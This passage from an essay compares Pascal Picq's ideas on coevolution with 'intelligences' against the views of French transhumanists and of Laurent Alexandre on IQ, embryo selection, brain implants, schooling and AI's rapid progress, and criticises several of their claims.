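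But Picq's "we" includes both the engineer who designs a system and the cashier it replaces. He doesn't explain who decides which machines get built or how people who object could stop one, and his own analogy with Schumpeter implies that inventors and entrepreneurs decide. Coevolution also doesn't guarantee a good result. Parasites coevolve with their hosts, and cattle coevolved with the farmers who milk and slaughter them. Picq says that people must coevolve "intelligently" with machines, but that word is his only ethical standard, and evolutionary theory can't define it.

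The group's own answer is to destroy the machinery. It argues that no general assembly could run the internet, the railways or the electricity grid, and that experts always end up in charge of complex and dangerous systems. This overlooks the difference between running a system and setting its limits. Engineers run the railways, but parliaments can decide where lines go and what safety rules apply. Picq could defend that kind of control over AI, and his complaint about politicians suggests it, but he does not develop the complaint into a proposal.

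Similar accusations have continued without his involvement. Nicolas Bonanni's *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?* (2025) is an open reply to Franck Cochoy, who had published a plea for humans to welcome AI. In its subtitle, Bonanni accuses the social sciences of doing AI's marketing. The point could also apply to the anthropology of intelligences. Chimpanzees and AI systems may both be worth studying, but companies build AI systems to sell, and this is easy to overlook in a theory that treats the two as neighbouring intelligences.

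### The transhumanists' own account

Roux would object to Picq's picture of transhumanism for a different reason. He agrees that the modern movement began among Californian libertarians in the late 1970s and early 1980s, with great faith in science and little concern for equality or the environment. But he says its activists, and many of its thinkers, became less radical from the late 1990s, before French critics discovered them. In internal surveys of the roughly 2,000 members of the World Transhumanist Association, later renamed Humanity+, more than 40 per cent called themselves technoprogressives (roughly, left-wing transhumanists), and about 20 per cent were libertarians.

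The French association is technoprogressive, and Roux describes it as sceptical of the movement's most famous promises. Many of its members reject absolute immortality as a religious idea. The association doesn't support those who freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them, and it doubts that a mind copied to a computer would still be the same person. Roux also dismisses the Singularity, the predicted point at which progress in AI would change civilisation beyond anything we can imagine, as more like a spiritual belief about the end of the world. He accepts that new technology may deepen inequality and asks for much more testing of products before they go on sale.

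Roux is describing his own side, but Dorthe's doctoral thesis, *Malédiction des objets absents* (2019), based on long fieldwork in the French association, supports part of his complaint. Dorthe found that critics rarely treat transhumanism as a movement of activists and instead point vaguely to distant powers such as Silicon Valley. But while Roux says the association puts environmental questions back at the centre, Dorthe found that transhumanists mostly show little interest in the ecological crisis. Picq's third coevolution, with its concern for other species and ecosystems, differs from the movement on this point.

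Picq mainly targets the loudest transhumanists. He writes about Californian prophets and Singularity University, but in the interview he attributes to "various transhumanist schools of thought" a single belief, that humanity peaked in the late twentieth century. That is unfair to Roux's association, but the choice of target is reasonable, because Roux himself concedes that the big technology companies are making the "real" transhumanism through their work on AI, robotics, bionics and ageing. His association had grown from little more than ten members to just over a hundred in three or four years, and it does not decide what those companies build.

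Even the moderate version includes augmentation, though. Roux hopes for longer healthy lives, new senses and bodies joined to machines. He also hopes that contact with artificial and animal intelligences will enrich people, which is close to what Picq says. They differ more over the brain. Roux says it has stayed the same for 200,000 years, with an aggression and a limited empathy suited to the Palaeolithic. He suspects that no revolution will change anything fundamental until neuroscience can alter people's moral dispositions. Picq thinks humans are very malleable and expects them to change without the transhumanists' artefacts. But he also thinks that technology can improve bodies and minds that have reached their "natural" limits, and a technoprogressive could say the same.

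## How does Picq's position differ from Laurent Alexandre's?

Laurent Alexandre is a French essayist who, like Warwick, warns that machines will surpass unaided human brains. He trained as a urological surgeon and then studied politics, business and public administration. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste*, he founded the health website Doctissimo, received half of the 140 million euros it sold for seven years later, and bought DNAVision, a genome-sequencing company.

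Pièces et main d'œuvre put Alexandre and Picq in the same camp, but searches have turned up no debate, joint interview or review in which the two answer each other. Picq may discuss Alexandre in his 2018 or 2019 book. For now, the comparison rests on what each has said separately.

### Cheap machines and expensive brains

Alexandre set out his main argument in *La Guerre des intelligences* (The War of Intelligences, 2017). In a review of the book, Picard (2018) quotes him calling intelligence "the mother of all inequalities". One of Alexandre's reasons is a 14-year gap in life expectancy between people with very high and low IQs.

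Alexandre thinks AI will make the inequality worse. He told Miailhe (2018), in *La géopolitique de l'IA et de la robotique*, that AI will be cheap while human intelligence remains expensive, so the least gifted and least innovative people risk losing out. He thinks education should come first but will not be enough, and that people will turn to technology to raise their intellectual capacities. He added that democracy will not survive if the present gaps in IQ persist.

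One of the book's scenarios comes close to the slogan. Alexandre expects "the Amish of intelligence", those who refuse enhancement, to remain a minority. Humanity would then split in two, and the unenhanced would count as mentally deficient only because the others had moved so far ahead. He also imagines a welfare benefit for "cognitive inferiority". Instead of Warwick's chimpanzees, Alexandre invokes the Neanderthals, whom he says our ancestors eliminated although they too were culturally advanced. The Neanderthals' disappearance is a poor example of higher intelligence winning, because their brains were as large as ours, researchers still dispute why they vanished, and most people outside Africa carry some of their DNA.

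Sources disagree on whether Alexandre is a transhumanist. Le Quotidien's headline calls him one, and the geneticist Axel Kahn called him the movement's ardent champion. But another article in the same paper, *Les nouveaux acteurs de la médecine vont tuer la mort*, reports that he distances himself from transhumanist ideas and calls the technology companies "barbarians". In a 2017 debate summarised by the bioethics site Gènéthique, he referred to transhumanists as "they" and said they are eugenists.

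His forecasts have also been inconsistent. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Trois jours chez les transhumanistes* describes him mocking Ray Kurzweil at a 2014 conference in Paris and dismissing the idea of gaining 200 years of life as a swindle at best. Two years earlier, he had told an audience that some of them would live to a thousand. The pamphlet is a satire narrated by a cyborg from 2211, so its quotations may be unreliable, but Le Quotidien also reports the thousand-year forecast.

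Alexandre does not accept the transhumanist label in any of these texts. He shares most of the programme, but often presents it as a prediction of what competition will force on people. In *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (2016), his dialogue with the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier, he says that we will go further "because we can", but also that he is sorry to see eugenics return unnoticed.

### One scale or many kinds?

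Picq speaks of intelligences in the plural, whereas Alexandre relies on IQ. Picard observes that Alexandre knows how crude the measure is but still builds much of his case on it. Using IQ allows Alexandre to rank whole countries. In the dialogue, Alexandre cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that selecting embryos could raise a country's average IQ by 60 points within a few decades, and concludes that eugenic countries would soon be the masters.

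Alexandre also applies the IQ scale to machines. The podcast description *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence* reports his claim in January 2025 that human intelligence would be a thousandth of AI's within a decade. It also mentions a gain of one IQ point every four and a half days, or about 81 points a year. But an IQ score only places a person relative to other people, with 100 as the average. The scale has no true zero, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70, and "a thousandth" of an intelligence means nothing. Once a machine beats every human on the test, the test cannot measure how far ahead it is.

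Picq's plural, "intelligences", describes the situation better. A program can write excellent code and be useless at interpreting a quarrel among apes, and no single number can measure both abilities. Besnier also attacks Alexandre's "fetish" for IQ, but on the grounds that tools and language have given humans alone a history. Picq would probably distinguish humans from other animals less sharply, since chimpanzees also make tools.

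Alexandre suggests replacing IQ with a "quotient of complementarity with artificial intelligence", which would measure how well a person works with AI. This is fairly close to Picq's augmented intelligence, although it is still a single score.

Picq and Alexandre disagree more sharply about how far people can change. Alexandre writes that DNA determines at least half of our intelligence and that "everything happens before birth". In April 2018 Kahn and 20 researchers protested in Le Monde against his remarks on heritability. A heritability of 50 per cent means that genetic differences account for half the variation in intelligence among people in a particular population, though it is often misread as half of each person's intelligence. It sets no limit on what better conditions could do for everyone in that population. Height is more heritable, yet average height rose steeply in the twentieth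 century.

Alexandre's own examples also fit Picq's view of humans as a malleable species. He says that regular cannabis use lowers IQ by eight points and that installing latrines raises it as surely as schooling does, because it reduces childhood infections. Neither would be possible if intelligence were fixed before birth. The falling scores of Norwegian conscripts fit Picq's view too.

### Must people be augmented?

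Alexandre's case for augmentation rests on competition. He cites a poll in which 13 per cent of French people approved of raising children's IQ by acting on the foetus, against 39 per cent of Chinese people. According to the satirical account of the 2014 conference, he said that parents who refuse to select their embryos will soon give in if they don't want their children to be servants to those who were selected. Parents could still refuse, but they would have to accept that disadvantage for their children.

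Alexandre also argues against dividing work between machines and people. His argument bears directly on Picq's "reasonable utopia", in which robots work and humans have leisure. The economist David Ricardo argued in 1817 that England and Portugal would both gain if each concentrated on what it did relatively best, cloth for England and wine for Portugal. By the same logic, AI could process genetic data to treat children with leukaemia while nurses comforted them. Alexandre told Miailhe that such specialisation makes economic sense but is suicidal, because humans would give up the technology that power depends on. He compared it to a defence industry that makes firecrackers in the age of the atomic bomb.

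This argument is a better reply to Picq than Alexandre's arguments about IQ, since it would hold however many kinds of intelligence there are. Picq shares the fear of handing over power, but he relies on people to stay active and alert. Alexandre thinks people will have to compete inside a network that joins brains to AI, and he reports Elon Musk's view that only a "mixed" brain can survive.

Joining the network might not help. An implant that gives someone access to an AI leaves most of the thinking to the AI, as using one on a phone does, and does not make the person any better at checking the result. It could also give others access to the person's mind. Alexandre himself warns in his 2017 book that our memories, convictions and freedom of thought will be open to manipulation.

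The biologist Jacques Testart, whose work led to France's first test-tube baby in 1982, rejects the remedy for a different reason. Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018) summarises their debate in the magazine La Vie. Alexandre distinguished "negative" eugenics (examining an embryo's DNA before deciding whether to implant it) from "positive" eugenics (choosing among several embryos or altering them). Testart replied that selection does both at once, because choosing the best embryo means discarding the others.

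Testart objects to any sorting of embryos by quality, so his objection would stand even if IQ measured intelligence perfectly and the selected children turned out as promised. Picq's emphasis on many intelligences gives a reason to doubt that IQ is a good measure, but someone could answer that doubt by selecting for several abilities instead of one.

Unlike Picq, Testart also says who should set the limits. He wants the United Nations to organise citizens' conventions whose limits would be legally binding. When Alexandre warned about falling behind, Testart answered that a country that loses a race to the edge can be better placed to survive. Alexandre doubted that anyone could stop science, and contrasted governments that think fifteen days ahead with a Chinese government that thinks fifty years ahead.

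### School, and the people left behind

In 2017 Alexandre called school an obsolete technology, arguing that genes matter more. His newer argument is about speed. In 2025 he and the essayist Olivier Babeau published *Ne faites plus d'études* (Stop Studying). What's Up Doc's *Dr Laurent Alexandre : « Les études de médecine ne servent à rien »* (2025) reported his advice to would-be doctors not to enrol, because they would lose ten years of their lives.

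In *Laurent Alexandre*, De Pape's interview for the Belgian site 21News, Alexandre instead recommends teaching oneself, taking very short courses and learning to direct AI systems. He says that if he were eighteen, he would start a company at once. He complains that universities have admitted young people who were not intelligent or brave enough, and says that today's world is not made for the lazy.

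Both men now tell people to work hard and use AI actively, and Alexandre's practical advice no longer requires an implant. They disagree about what a person needs to know first. Picq wants people to study animal, human and artificial minds, but he offers no detailed plan for schools. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives some support to Picq's view over a rush to practice, because programmers who learned a new library with an AI assistant understood it less well afterwards than those who learned without one. A student who skips medical school may get a diagnosis from a program but be unable to tell if it is wrong. Alexandre could answer that a ten-year degree is a slow way to acquire that knowledge, and the experiment does not show how long training should last.

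They also disagree about who is in danger. Picq thinks it is anyone who becomes passive, however clever, while Alexandre thinks it is mainly the less gifted. In an interview apparently from early 2024, Revue Politique et Parlementaire's *L'Europe face à l'intelligence artificielle*, Alexandre predicted a "gigantic" wave of marginalised people, like France's yellow-vest protesters. He expected this to push parents to accept brain implants and embryo selection for their children.

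Alexandre's own forecasts about jobs don't fit this picture well. He told Miailhe that versatile robots able to replace a cleaner would not be common before 2030, because robotics advances more slowly than AI. Yet in his 2017 book he predicts that orthodontists will disappear by 2030 and doctors will be reduced to the role of today's nurses. On that timetable, cleaners would keep their jobs while people with long degrees lost theirs, so a high IQ would be poor protection. In April 2026, according to an unofficial summary by Mind Map IA, he told a National Assembly inquiry that AI already surpassed experts at several cognitive tasks, above all programming.

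### AI has outrun the implants

Alexandre has been more right about AI than about augmentation. In the Revue Politique et Parlementaire interview, he expected AI to overtake the human brain within 1,000 to 2,000 days, or between about late 2026 and the summer of 2029. The claim is too vague to check exactly, but progress since then has been very fast. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects. The best agent at the time matched or beat a human professional on 2.5 per cent of them, and later agents have improved on that score.

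Progress in mathematics has been just as quick. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems earned a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils, by solving four of the six problems, though some solutions took days of computing. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limit, which was enough for gold. AI has since solved problems that research mathematicians had left open.

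Retinal implants have advanced more slowly than Alexandre hoped. In 2016 he hoped that by 2025 implants with tens of thousands of pixels would give real visual comfort to people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The PRIMA implant, tested on 38 people with the disease in a trial published in October 2025, has 378 pixels. It helped many of them read letters again, but it does not give anyone better sight than a healthy eye.

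Brain implants are also repairs. Aivancity says Musk's company Neuralink originally aimed to restore functions lost to paralysis, blindness or the nerve disease ALS. The company said in September 2025 that twelve people had its device, which lets paralysed users control a computer by thought. Even if that number has since grown a hundredfold, far more people use AI. The implants that surgeons routinely fit, for deafness or Parkinson's disease, also treat illness.

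Healthy adults cannot yet choose between "augment" and "be left behind". Nobody sells an implant that would let a translator or programmer keep up with AI, so people who lose work to it will not have lost it by refusing surgery. Embryo selection is even slower, since a child selected in 2026 will not be an adult until 2044, long after the date by which Alexandre expects AI to overtake us. He told the Revue that implants will become as cheap as mobile phones, but cheaper chips would not reduce the surgeon's time or the years of safety trials.

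This supports Picq's case against Warwick's remedy but doesn't answer the worry behind it. Employers pay for a finished task, whatever kind of intelligence produced it. If AI does a translator's work for a hundredth of the price, the social and emotional gifts she has and the program lacks are little comfort unless someone will pay for them. By Ricardo's argument, she would still have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but that work might not pay enough to live on. Alexandre adds that AI's emotional incompetence is temporary.

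Recognising many intelligences does not give anyone power either, as the great apes' decline shows. Both men eventually accept a guaranteed income, though Picq's is for everyone and Alexandre's is only for people who cannot compete. In either case, the recipients could no longer pressure the machines' owners by striking.
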